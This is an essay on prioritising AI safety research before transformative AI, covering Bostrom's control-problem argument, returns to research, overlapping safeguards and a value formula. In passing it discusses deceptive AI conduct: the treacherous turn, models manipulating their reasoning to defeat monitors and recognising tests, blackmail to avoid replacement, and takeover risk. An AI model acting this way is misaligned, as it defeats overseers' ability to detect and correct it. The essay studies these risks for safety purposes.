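# Which AI safety problems to solve before transformative AI, and how early solutions change the odds of a good outcome

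## The transition to machine intelligence and the case for early solutions

The machine intelligence transition is the period in which AI systems match and then exceed humans at most intellectual work. Some philosophers and computer scientists think it could end in human extinction, and that safety research done beforehand would make this less likely. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He said people should work out how to control a superintelligent machine before anyone can build one. He granted that some parts of a solution may have to wait until engineers know the machine's design, but said that the more of it people finish in advance, the better the odds that the transition goes well.

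On this view, early work can help even if it falls short of a complete solution, and each further piece that researchers finish in time should help somewhat more. How far this holds depends on several assumptions, most of which come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that preceded the talk.

### Terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly all fields. Bostrom thinks one could arrive through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own design and each improvement speeds up the next.

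Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, explains that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used the term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, contrasts it with superintelligence, which is defined by what a system can do. A very large number of systems, each no cleverer than a good engineer, could transform the economy even if none of them were superintelligent. Some safety problems would then need to be solved well before others.

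The control problem, as Bostrom calls it, is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. He compares it to the difficulty of hiring someone to act on one's behalf. A sponsor who pays programmers to build an AI can use background checks and audits to guard against misconduct by the programmers, but Bostrom thinks the programmers need new techniques to control the AI. He sorts the candidate techniques into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by confining it to an isolated computer or installing tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes its goals, and corresponds to what researchers now call alignment.

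More recently, researchers have used "AI control" in a narrower sense, to mean monitoring and restricting systems that their developers do not trust, so that the systems cannot do serious harm even if they try. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper and others coordinated, makes a similar division. One chapter covers building trustworthy systems, and another, on control, covers monitoring, intervention and research on how society can withstand AI-related shocks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also separates the two. Both chapters concern the control problem in Bostrom's wider sense.

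A good outcome here means a transition without human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Solving the control problem would not guarantee one, because a superintelligence that does what its makers intend is only as safe as they are. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends other preparations, such as institutions that prevent an extreme and lasting concentration of power.

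The transition is probably under way. In December 2026 AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. No publicly known system outperforms people at nearly everything, so superintelligence still lies ahead. In his talk Bostrom reported a survey that asked AI experts when there would be an even chance of human-level machines, able to do almost any job as well as an adult. The median answer was 2040 or 2050. Since capable AI already exists, "before the transition" now means, for safety research, before the arrival of systems powerful enough to cause a permanent disaster if their aims are wrong.

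### The argument in *Superintelligence*

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by trying it on a small scale, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. In chapter 9 Bostrom argues that this method fails for a superintelligence. A system that can plan far ahead could behave well while it was weak and under observation, then pursue other aims once nobody could stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. Good behaviour in testing would then be weak evidence that the system is safe, so developers need a control method before it becomes superintelligent, and the method has to work in the first such system.

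In chapter 14, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as people remain in some condition, from step risks, which come from a single transition and end when it is over. An asteroid strike is a state risk because its cumulative chance grows with every year of exposure. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running twice as fast does not halve it. The creation of superintelligence, if it happens quickly, would be a step risk whose size depends on "what preparations had been made". Bostrom judged the state risks of 2014 to be low, so a ten-year delay would add little danger and could make later steps considerably safer by leaving more time to prepare.

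Bostrom suggests, however, that time matters only as a stand-in for how much progress people have made on the control problem when the intelligence explosion begins, and how skilled they are by then at applying that progress and improvising whatever is missing. Speeding up everything equally would change only the dates. He used this to argue that making people smarter would help on balance even if it brought machine intelligence sooner, because he thought the control problem requires insight and leaves little room for trial and error, whereas AI development depends heavily on experiment.

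That contrast is less convincing now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* emphasizes evaluating systems and verifying that they work as specified, and much of that work is experimental. If trial and error is important for safety, some progress has to wait until there are systems to experiment on, and calendar time matters more than Bostrom allowed.

In chapter 15 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information earlier than we otherwise would. A mathematician who solves a famous problem may show great brilliance and still benefit the world very little, if somebody else would soon have solved it and nobody needed the answer in the meantime. On this view, many of the old questions of philosophy can wait for a superintelligence, which would answer them better, but we need to work out how to survive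 its arrival beforehand.

Even so, in 2014 Bostrom gave first place to strategic analysis, meaning the search for considerations that could overturn one's view of what to aim for, and to building a community of capable funders and researchers. He listed progress on the technical safety problems after these, among more specific measures. A few years later, however, his lecture slides *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* listed control methods that scale with a system's abilities, alongside AI governance, among the things to solve now.

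### Differential technological development

The policy idea behind the argument is differential technological development, the attempt to influence the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come first. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Under the 2014 version of the principle, societies should slow down technologies that raise existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and speed up those that lower it.

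Bostrom argues that even if continued research will eventually give people every important technological capability, it still matters when they obtain each one, who gets it first and what else exists by then. He largely grants, for the sake of argument, scientists' common objection that if a technology is possible, somebody will build it, whatever one government decides. But the order in which technologies arrive can change the risks. For example, a superintelligence could reduce the dangers of advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not reduce the dangers of superintelligence. Humanity would therefore face only the risks of superintelligence if it came first, but the risks of both if nanotechnology did.

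For AI, the protective technology is a set of control methods, and the dangerous one is a superintelligence without them. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, who examine when such a policy is workable, note that people usually invoke the concept to argue for accelerating technologies that reduce risk. The case for early safety research rests only on this half of the principle, so the research can succeed even if nobody manages to slow AI down. Bostrom doubted that anyone had much influence over the pace of computer hardware, so this is an advantage.

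Nicholas Agar, in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, attacks the other half. He thinks it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the control problem, and he does not want fear of very improbable disasters to delay the benefits of AI. Bostrom also sees a downside to delay, since almost everyone now alive will by default be dead within a century and so has a personal reason to hurry. In 2026 he returned to this trade-off with a formal model of timing. But Agar's argument does little to weaken the case for early research, because a confident forecast that people will solve the control problem presumably depends on some of them working on it.

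A more practical difficulty is that some technologies are linked, so that work on one tends to produce the other. Bostrom calls this technology coupling. His example is whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software. Even if emulation were a safer route to machine intelligence, research towards it might first produce a crude brain-inspired AI that is less safe than the alternatives. Safety research faces a similar problem when its results also make AI systems more capable.

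### Four premises

Bostrom does not set out the case for early solutions in numbered steps, but it rests on four premises:

1. The danger at the transition depends on how much of the control problem people have solved by then.
2. Some mistakes at the transition are beyond repair afterwards.
3. Early work adds to what people have solved in time.
4. Developers use the solutions.

Each of these can be partly true, and the shortfalls compound. Suppose half of all early results would not otherwise have been found in time, and developers adopt half of those. Then only a quarter of early results make any difference, and the size of that difference still depends on how much danger each one removes.

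Preparation matters only if the transition is neither safe in any case nor hopeless whatever anyone does. Even then, some partial solutions may not help, because some methods may protect only when they are complete. For example, an engineer trying to confine a system might remove its robot arms and network cable but overlook that it could send radio signals by shuffling the electrons in its circuits. A metal cage would block those signals, but Bostrom wonders how many similar gaps nobody has noticed. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, treats capability control as ineffective and motivation selection as the only method with a chance of working, but in the book itself Bostrom recommends physical confinement as an extra precaution.

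The second premise makes the case urgent. "It also looks like we will only get one chance," Bostrom writes in the preface, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. This assumes the system is strong enough to stop them, which is most likely if one project pulls far ahead during a fast climb to superintelligence. If the climb took years, people would have more time to notice and correct errors, and more of the safety work could wait. Bostrom also doesn't think every error would be fatal. A superintelligence with a sound basic design would gradually repair its own flaws, so the first design has to be reliable but can be far from ideal. It could probably correct poor starting beliefs by learning. He worries more about decision theory, the rules by which a system chooses among actions, because a system that starts with bad enough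 rules may never see a reason to change them.

Early work can add nothing if others would have reached the same result in time, or if the result does not fit the systems that developers eventually build. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable that illustrates the second problem. Some sparrows fly off to find an owl egg, hoping to raise an owl that will help them build nests. The few who stay behind to study owl-taming find it extremely hard without an owl to practise on. Researchers in 2026 are better placed because they can experiment on capable systems, although these may still differ in important ways from the systems that pose the main danger.

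The fourth premise concerns what developers must give up for safety as much as what they know about it. In a simple race model that Bostrom describes, each team divides its resources between speed and safety. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, and in equilibrium every team spends nothing on safety. This result is weaker when teams differ greatly in ability or have a stake in each other's success. In his lecture slides, Bostrom considers a case in which developers share so much that none has a lead. He expects disaster in that case if safety requires significant extra work after the AI is finished, or if operating safely at first makes the system perform significantly worse. Early research can reduce both the work left at the end and the performance lost to precautions.

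A team without close rivals may also resist switching to a safer approach. Bostrom imagines a project that has spent millions of dollars and years of work on a prototype, then learns that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. He would much prefer a developer that reliably gave up the prototype, but admits that such institutions are hard to build.

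## How the share of problems solved changes the odds

Bostrom claims that finishing more of the work beforehand improves the odds, but this could be true in several ways. Each further piece of research might help about as much as the last, it might help less, or it might do almost nothing until researchers have nearly the whole solution. Anyone deciding how much safety research to fund needs some idea of which of these is true.

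### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much work the control problem will take, even to within a factor of ten. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what returns to expect from work on problems like that. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D, the amount of money or researcher-years needed to solve it completely, and that any smaller amount achieves nothing. Since nobody knows D in advance, the chance of success after putting in an amount z is the probability that D is no greater than z.

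He counts people as very uncertain if they would put no more than 30% of their probability on any range from X to 10X. A simple way to represent such uncertainty is to pick a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y, and spread the probability evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. Each factor of ten is then equally likely to contain the answer, and

chance of success after spending z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

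For example, suppose the difficulty lies between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. That range covers four factors of ten, so each has a 25% chance of containing the difficulty. A thousand researcher-years of work then gives a 25% chance of success, 10,000 gives 50% and 100,000 gives 75%. Each doubling of the total adds about 7.5 percentage points, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, with a hundredth of the extra work. The chance that one more researcher-year brings success is 1/(z ln(y/x)), where z is the total so far and x and y are the lower and upper bounds on the difficulty. This chance halves whenever the total doubles. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses this result to compare research aimed at early and late arrival dates for AI.

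These forecasts apply before anyone starts work. If researchers spend 10,000 researcher-years and the problem remains unsolved, they can rule out every lower difficulty, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success rather than 7.5%. This increase follows from the assumption that some amount of work below the upper limit is enough, but some problems have no solution. Failure is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the problem is hard or only that the approach was bad (Wu 2026, *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*). In Wu's model, the best strategy alternates between looking for new approaches and pursuing existing ones.

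A field made up of many separate problems gives a similar curve to a single all-or-nothing problem. This answers a reader on LessWrong who doubted, in response to Cotton-Barratt's essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, that technical progress is all-or-nothing. Suppose the problems' difficulties range over several factors of ten, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. Then about as many problems have difficulties between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 100 and 1,000, and Cotton-Barratt notes that solving the harder batch takes ten times as much work for the same total benefit.

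The logarithmic curve is only a rough fit. In one of his examples, researchers work at once on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total effort goes from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of a further unit falls by a factor of 1.4, while the curve predicts a factor of 2. He expects larger errors near the beginning and end of a field. He also leaves out fields in which one discovery matters far more than the rest, and the control problem could be one of these.

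Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research as evidence. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while their number grew exponentially. None of these fields had to finish by a deadline, so the evidence supports a logarithmic curve but doesn't show how far along it safety researchers will get in time.

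### The S-shaped curve

Spreading the probability evenly represents not knowing how hard the job is. People who have some idea of the difficulty put most of their probability on a middle range, so their estimated chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as the share of problems solved grows. If part of the job is routine work of known size, the chance stays at zero until that work is complete.

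Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, refers to a curve like this in *Success without dignity* (2023). He writes that humanity is not "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", so every improvement helps. On a logistic curve, equal steps of progress multiply the odds by the same factor. A research programme that doubles the odds of a good outcome would raise a 50% chance to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points. It would raise a 2% chance to just under 4% and a 98% chance to 99%, gains of only one or two points.

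If making AI safe takes almost no extra effort, developers will probably do it without much help. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* concludes that in easy scenarios more resources should go to misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics. If safety is nearly impossible, another few hundred researchers barely change the odds, and it makes more sense to try to stop or slow AI development. Even then, a small contribution can still matter if it is part of an effort large enough to reach the point where further progress raises the odds sharply.

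The same essay suggests thinking of alignment research as covering one scenario after another, from the easiest to the hardest. A method that works in every scenario up to some level of difficulty adds the probability of those scenarios to the total chance of a good outcome, but it doesn't help if alignment turns out to be harder than that. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how likely we think each level of difficulty is.

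Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) that the risk of AI takeover is 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. His estimate falls to 13% if the leading country has one to three years of lead time to spend on safety, and to 7% if the world spends about ten years on it. On these numbers, most of the benefit comes from the first few years, and the rest of the decade removes only six more percentage points. However, these are one person's judgements, and the plans differ in political will as well as in research. Charbel-Raphael, another researcher, objects that the leading country would not really have one to three years to spend, because of competition from China.

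### Necessary problems and overlapping safeguards

So far we have treated the control problem as a single quantity of work, but it has parts, and the value of solving one part depends on how they combine.

Suppose safety requires solutions to five separate problems, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready in time. The chance of having all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. Solving one of the problems raises this to 41%, solving a second raises it to 51%, and solving the other three raises it to 64%, 80% and then 100%. Each solution adds more than the one before, from eight percentage points for the first to twenty for the last.

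One badly neglected problem can also keep the overall chance low. If four of the five problems are at 80% and the other is at 20%, the overall chance is 8%. Raising the neglected problem by ten points adds about four points to the overall chance, while raising any of the others by ten adds about one.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks there is a neglected problem of this kind. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he argues that a system's abilities will generalise to new situations better than its alignment does, and that every workable plan probably has to deal with this. If he is right, progress on other problems has little effect until somebody solves this one.

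When safeguards back each other up, partial progress helps from the start, since even one safeguard that fails half the time halves the risk. A developer might train a system to be honest, monitor its reasoning, restrict its access to computers, test it before release and watch it afterwards. If each safeguard fails half the time and the failures are independent, all five fail together only about 3% of the time. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes an approach of this sort, in which developers aim to catch and correct misaligned systems even if they can't reliably avoid creating them.

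But the failures may have a common cause. Suppose each safeguard still fails half the time, but in a fifth of cases some property of the system defeats all five together. In the other cases, they fail independently. The chance that all five fail is then 21%, instead of the 3% it would be if every failure were independent. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower that 21% by about ten percentage points, while adding a sixth safeguard with the same weakness would lower it by less than half a point.

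Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine seven alignment techniques and seven ways they can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. They note that if every technique failed in the same conditions, using several would protect no better than using one. Beren Millidge, in *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), accepts that a powerful misaligned system might break all its safeguards at once, but thinks this unlikely because the system wouldn't know exactly what they were. His argument is weaker now that AI systems do so much of their developers' work, because they may learn what the safeguards are.

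Greater capability can itself weaken several safeguards at once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the company is gradually losing the ability to rely on its main monitoring method, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and much smarter even without writing it down. Such a model may also be better at recognising tests, which would make testing less reliable too.

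Some plans are designed to depend on few conditions and to have more than one way of meeting them. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher prefer building the means to halt AI development and then halting it, a strategy that depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways.

### How hard the problem is

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment could be. The scale runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, to "impossible". Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but that the evidence does not rule out alignment being as hard as Apollo.

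*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay from early 2026, gives amounts of work for points on this scale, mostly using rough estimates from language models. Steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety has had 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle estimate of 10,000, and the essay's guess is that 10–20% of the job is done.

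Those figures allow a rough calculation with the logarithmic curve. If 10,000 researcher-years have not been enough, and the true requirement could be anything up to the size of Apollo, the next doubling has about a 12% chance of being enough. Reaching even odds would take a total of about 190,000 researcher-years, nearly twenty times the work so far. P versus NP doesn't fit this calculation, because mathematicians have spent only a few thousand person-years on it. If alignment resembles P versus NP, the field needs a new idea, and hiring more people may not produce one.

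Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Soares are at the pessimistic end. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training can produce a system that follows instructions at first and later pursues any of a huge number of unforeseen aims, nearly all incompatible with human survival. On their view, we are on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where ordinary safety research can barely improve the odds in time, which is why MIRI now works mainly for a pause. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that the argument has some force but doesn't justify their confidence, since people might first build a trustworthy system about as capable as a human researcher and have it solve the remaining safety problems.

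The odds of a good outcome depend heavily on how long people can work with systems close to human level before far stronger ones arrive. In the comments under *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, one critic estimates that having three years to do this would make AI takeover about a third as likely. Someone who agrees could reasonably aim their research at futures with such a period, even if other futures are more likely, because those are the futures where extra work changes the outcome.

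Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models from human feedback, was long one of the field's relative optimists. In November 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people can no longer stop them (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He puts the risk over three years near 50%, assuming that AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

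These estimates put Christiano near the steep part of the curve, where preparation matters a great deal. They reflect the speed of AI progress as much as the difficulty of alignment. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month were among the things that changed his mind. A high risk estimate does not by itself show that someone thinks alignment is very hard, because they may think it only moderately hard and still expect disaster with so little time left. Greenblatt's figures range from 7% to 75% for this reason.

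Optimists can point to real successes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that simple changes to training proved very effective in 2025. One set of changes cut "agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid replacement, to essentially zero in the company's tests. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because he saw no point in further speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If Garriga-Alonso is right, we are on the upper flat part of the curve, where further speculative work adds little. Dalrymple's estimate puts us close to it, but because the remaining risk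 is human extinction, reducing it by even one percentage point would be worth a lot.

Leike himself says researchers are still working in "easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. Hubinger similarly says that models have mostly displayed misaligned behaviour openly so far. Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which could reward a system for gathering power. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem, and in late 2025 he thought developers had hardly begun such training. The successes of 2025 are therefore good evidence that people can correct faults they can see, but much weaker evidence about hidden faults.

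The amount of safety needed also rises with capability. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have been better aligned, but the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. So researchers could solve more problems every year and still fall further short of the safety needed. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies' plans might work in combination, but nobody has a strong argument that they will.

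We may not be safe even if alignment falls at the easy end of Olah's scale. Hubinger thinks Anthropic could handle a problem as hard as building the steam engine. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that we would probably die anyway unless governments and developers took the risk more seriously. The right policy depends heavily on how hard alignment is, so measuring the difficulty could be very valuable in itself. *Understanding how hard alignment is* suggests that this may be significantly easier than solving alignment, although earlier attempts to find predictions that would settle the dispute over difficulty mostly failed.

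### False assurance

A partial solution could make things worse by making people overconfident, even though solving more problems never does so on the curves so far. For example, a developer whose system has obvious faults might have a 20% chance of releasing it anyway, with a 50% chance of disaster if it does, so the overall risk is 10%. Researchers then find a method that removes the visible faults and some hidden ones, which lowers the chance of disaster after release to 30%. If the developer is now 60% likely to release the system, the overall risk rises to 18%. The method would have helped only if the chance of release had stayed below a third.

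*AI Safety Strategies Landscape* warns of this "illusion of control" and attributes it to the difficulty of measuring safety. Feedback training, which rewards answers that people like, is a plausible example. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton and Christiano called it a temporary band-aid at the Hinton Lectures. If developers train away the bad behaviour they can find, a system that passes their tests may be safe or may only be better at hiding the rest.

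There is some evidence that models' good behaviour in tests is not mainly for show. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training data that had made the model more likely to notice when it was being tested. If its good behaviour had been mainly for show, it should have behaved worse afterwards. According to Leike, the finished model noticed tests much less and was also much less misaligned. This result comes from a 2025 model and is less reassuring about systems whose reasoning people can no longer follow.

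The strength of the objection depends on what developers would do without the partial solution. If competition would make them release the system anyway, false confidence changes little, and almost any reduction in danger is a gain. False confidence matters more if developers are prepared to stop. Pachocki wants confidence in safety to limit how fast companies scale up their systems, and under such a rule a misleading test could lead a company to proceed with a dangerous system.

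OpenAI has tried to protect models' private reasoning from this problem, so that it remains useful as evidence. The company avoids rewarding or punishing what a model writes there, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. This means giving up an easy way to make its models look better in exchange for a better chance of finding out when they aren't.

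## How to rank safety problems

There are more open problems in AI safety than people to work on them, so researchers and funders have to choose. Many researchers and funders start with three criteria. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem would be solved if effort increased by some proportion, such as doubling. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem, which determines how much one more person would increase that effort in proportion.

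With these definitions, the three quantities multiply:

good done per extra researcher = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort per extra researcher)

One more researcher adds 10% to a field of ten people and 0.1% to a field of a thousand. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, that researcher does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve gives the same result.

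### Scoring open problems

Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, gave twelve research problems between one and three dots on each criterion.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making models averse to gaining power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honesty | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral philosophy research by AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
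| Cooperation among AI systems and people | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Detecting anomalies | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding hidden behaviour in models | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Understanding models' inner workings (transparency) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AI for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI to help political leaders decide | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Reliable estimates of a model's uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |

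The raters gave a short reason for each score. They rated power aversion highly neglected because only a handful of people worked on it in 2022. It lost a dot for tractability because it relies on systems that make long sequences of decisions, a less developed area of machine learning. Transparency already had plenty of money and researchers, and the raters thought the field had missed its own goals.

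Nine of the twelve problems have full marks for importance, so the ranking depends mostly on the other two columns. Multiplying the dots puts power aversion, honesty, moral decision-making and cyberdefence in a tie for first place with 18, and transparency last with 3. But the dots only put problems in order, so a problem with three dots for importance might matter a hundred times as much as one with two. Multiplying treats it as mattering only one and a half times as much.

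The scores also depend on how the fields are divided. Honesty research includes examining a model's internals to find what it represents as true, which is also transparency research, yet honesty scores 18 and transparency 3. Hendrycks told the Alignment Newsletter that in an earlier list of problems, he and his co-authors had avoided a broad call for interpretability and instead picked narrower problems that were more tractable and neglected. A reader of the 2022 list questioned cooperation's top score for neglectedness, because Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on learning in groups of AI agents in 2020 alone.

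Woodside and Hendrycks also consider whether work on each problem would make AI systems more capable in general, which could bring the danger sooner. They therefore prefer research on honesty to research on truthfulness. Honesty requires only that a model's statements match its beliefs, while truthfulness also requires them to be correct, and making models correct more often makes them more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a more general guide to analysing existential risk from AI.

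### What a deadline changes

The three criteria work well for a problem like malaria, where a cure found ten years late would still save many lives. But a safety method found after an irreversible disaster is useless, so we need to ask further questions about each safety problem.

One consideration is whether people have to solve the problem before the transition. If they could repair the damage afterwards, or live with the problem for a while, it may be important without being urgent. Another is the problem's serial depth, which is the number of research steps that have to follow one another. A problem that needs ten such steps of a year each will take at least ten years, however many people work on it.

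We also need to know whether the result will carry over to later systems. Researchers who study hidden behaviour often plant it in a model themselves and then test whether their methods can find it. Woodside and Hendrycks note the objection that these methods might not help if a dangerous system hides its behaviour very differently. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) contains a similar worry that researchers could spend years making neural networks safe, only for advanced AI to use an entirely different design.

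Finally, somebody else might solve the problem in time anyway. Cotton-Barratt notes in a project summary that work on distant problems can happen later, when more people are available, while work on near-term problems has to happen now or not at all. Ordinary progress in AI may also solve some problems. Woodside and Hendrycks expect moral decision-making to become easier as models understand the world better. They expect power aversion to become harder, because seeking power works better as models become more capable.

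### A formula for comparing problems

We can combine these questions in a simple formula for the value of a research project:

value = R × s × (1 − c) × k

- **R** is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, if people have a working solution in time. It is close to zero for problems that can wait.
- **s** is the chance of solving the problem that the project adds, in cases where nobody else would solve it in time. It is low for problems with great serial depth and little time left.
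- **c** is the chance that other people or AI systems would solve it in time anyway.
- **k** is the chance that the result still applies to the systems that pose the main danger.

R corresponds to importance and s to tractability. Neglectedness affects both s and c, because in a crowded field an extra team adds less and others are more likely to solve the problem first. To compare projects fairly, we have to give each the same budget.

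The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Project | R | s | c | k | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory of agents | 10 points | 1% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.024 points |
| Tests for hidden aims in models | 4 points | 5% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.060 points |
| Product reliability | 3 points | 10% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.014 points |

The theory project addresses the most important problem but ranks second, because it will probably fail and its results may not fit real systems. Although the reliability project is the most likely to succeed, it ranks last because companies would almost certainly do the work anyway to sell their products. The tests rank first, although they have the best figure only in the last column. Their value of 0.060 percentage points means that the project prevents a catastrophe in about six cases out of ten thousand.

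This order is sensitive to the estimates. If k for the theory project were 0.8 instead of 0.3, its value would rise to 0.064 points, placing it first. A small change in c can matter just as much when c is close to one. Lowering c from 0.95 to 0.75 for product reliability would multiply that project's value by five and put it first instead. Two people could therefore rank these projects in opposite orders mainly because they disagree about what companies will do unprompted.

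*AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (2025), which Michael Dickens wrote for the research group Rethink Priorities, sets aside several problems other than alignment, such as the welfare of digital minds and the risk that humanity acts on mistaken moral views. Dickens argues that if transformative AI can help solve these problems, working on them now has little benefit, and if it can't, there is little hope of solving them before it arrives. He is in effect guessing that either c is close to one or s is close to zero.

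But a 50% chance that AI will solve a problem in time only halves the value of early work, and a large R could easily make up for that. The argument therefore depends on s being tiny when AI doesn't solve the problem in time. Dickens says the decision deserved much more attention than he gave it.

### Guessed inputs

Nobody can measure any of the four quantities directly. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine, which is larger than the gap of less than a factor of five between first and last place in the example. Estimates of tractability differ especially widely. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, rates AI risk as moderately tractable in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, but adds that assessments "vary enormously". Surveys of experts can average out individual errors, but not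 errors that the whole field shares.

Expectations about k have been wrong before. In a 2016 article, Kumar thought human-level AI would probably be designed very differently from the neural networks of the time. The leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks, so a funder who had relied on that forecast would have undervalued research on them.

The inputs can also vary together. Kumar suggests that researchers should stick to the most essential safety work if human-level AI is five years away, but can do more theory if it is thirty years away. Suppose the two dates are equally likely, and the theory project in our example has no chance of success by the early date and a 2% chance by the late one. Its average chance of success is still 1%. But a late date also gives other people more time, so c might be zero in the early case and 0.4 in the late one. If we calculate the value for each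 date and then average the two, we get 0.018 points rather than 0.024.

Some kinds of work are also easier to model than others. Max Dalton, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's, built a model to estimate how extra money and people turn into progress on safety. According to Kumar, it suited technical projects with clear feedback better than strategic or ethical research, whose effects are hard to quantify. Funders who trust such a model too much will tend to neglect work it can't represent.

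The method is still useful for finding projects with a fatal weakness. If companies are nearly certain to solve a problem themselves, or a result is nearly certain not to carry over, the other three estimates hardly matter. We can also use the method to decide which facts are worth finding out. In the example, theory ranks above testing only if k is above 0.75, so evidence about whether theoretical results apply to real systems would be more useful than a better estimate of R.

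### Problems that matter only together

Giving each problem a single value of R ignores how solutions depend on one another. Woodside and Hendrycks write that alignment will matter very little if attackers can hack an aligned system and change its aims. They add that systems that monitor AI must themselves be hard to fool.

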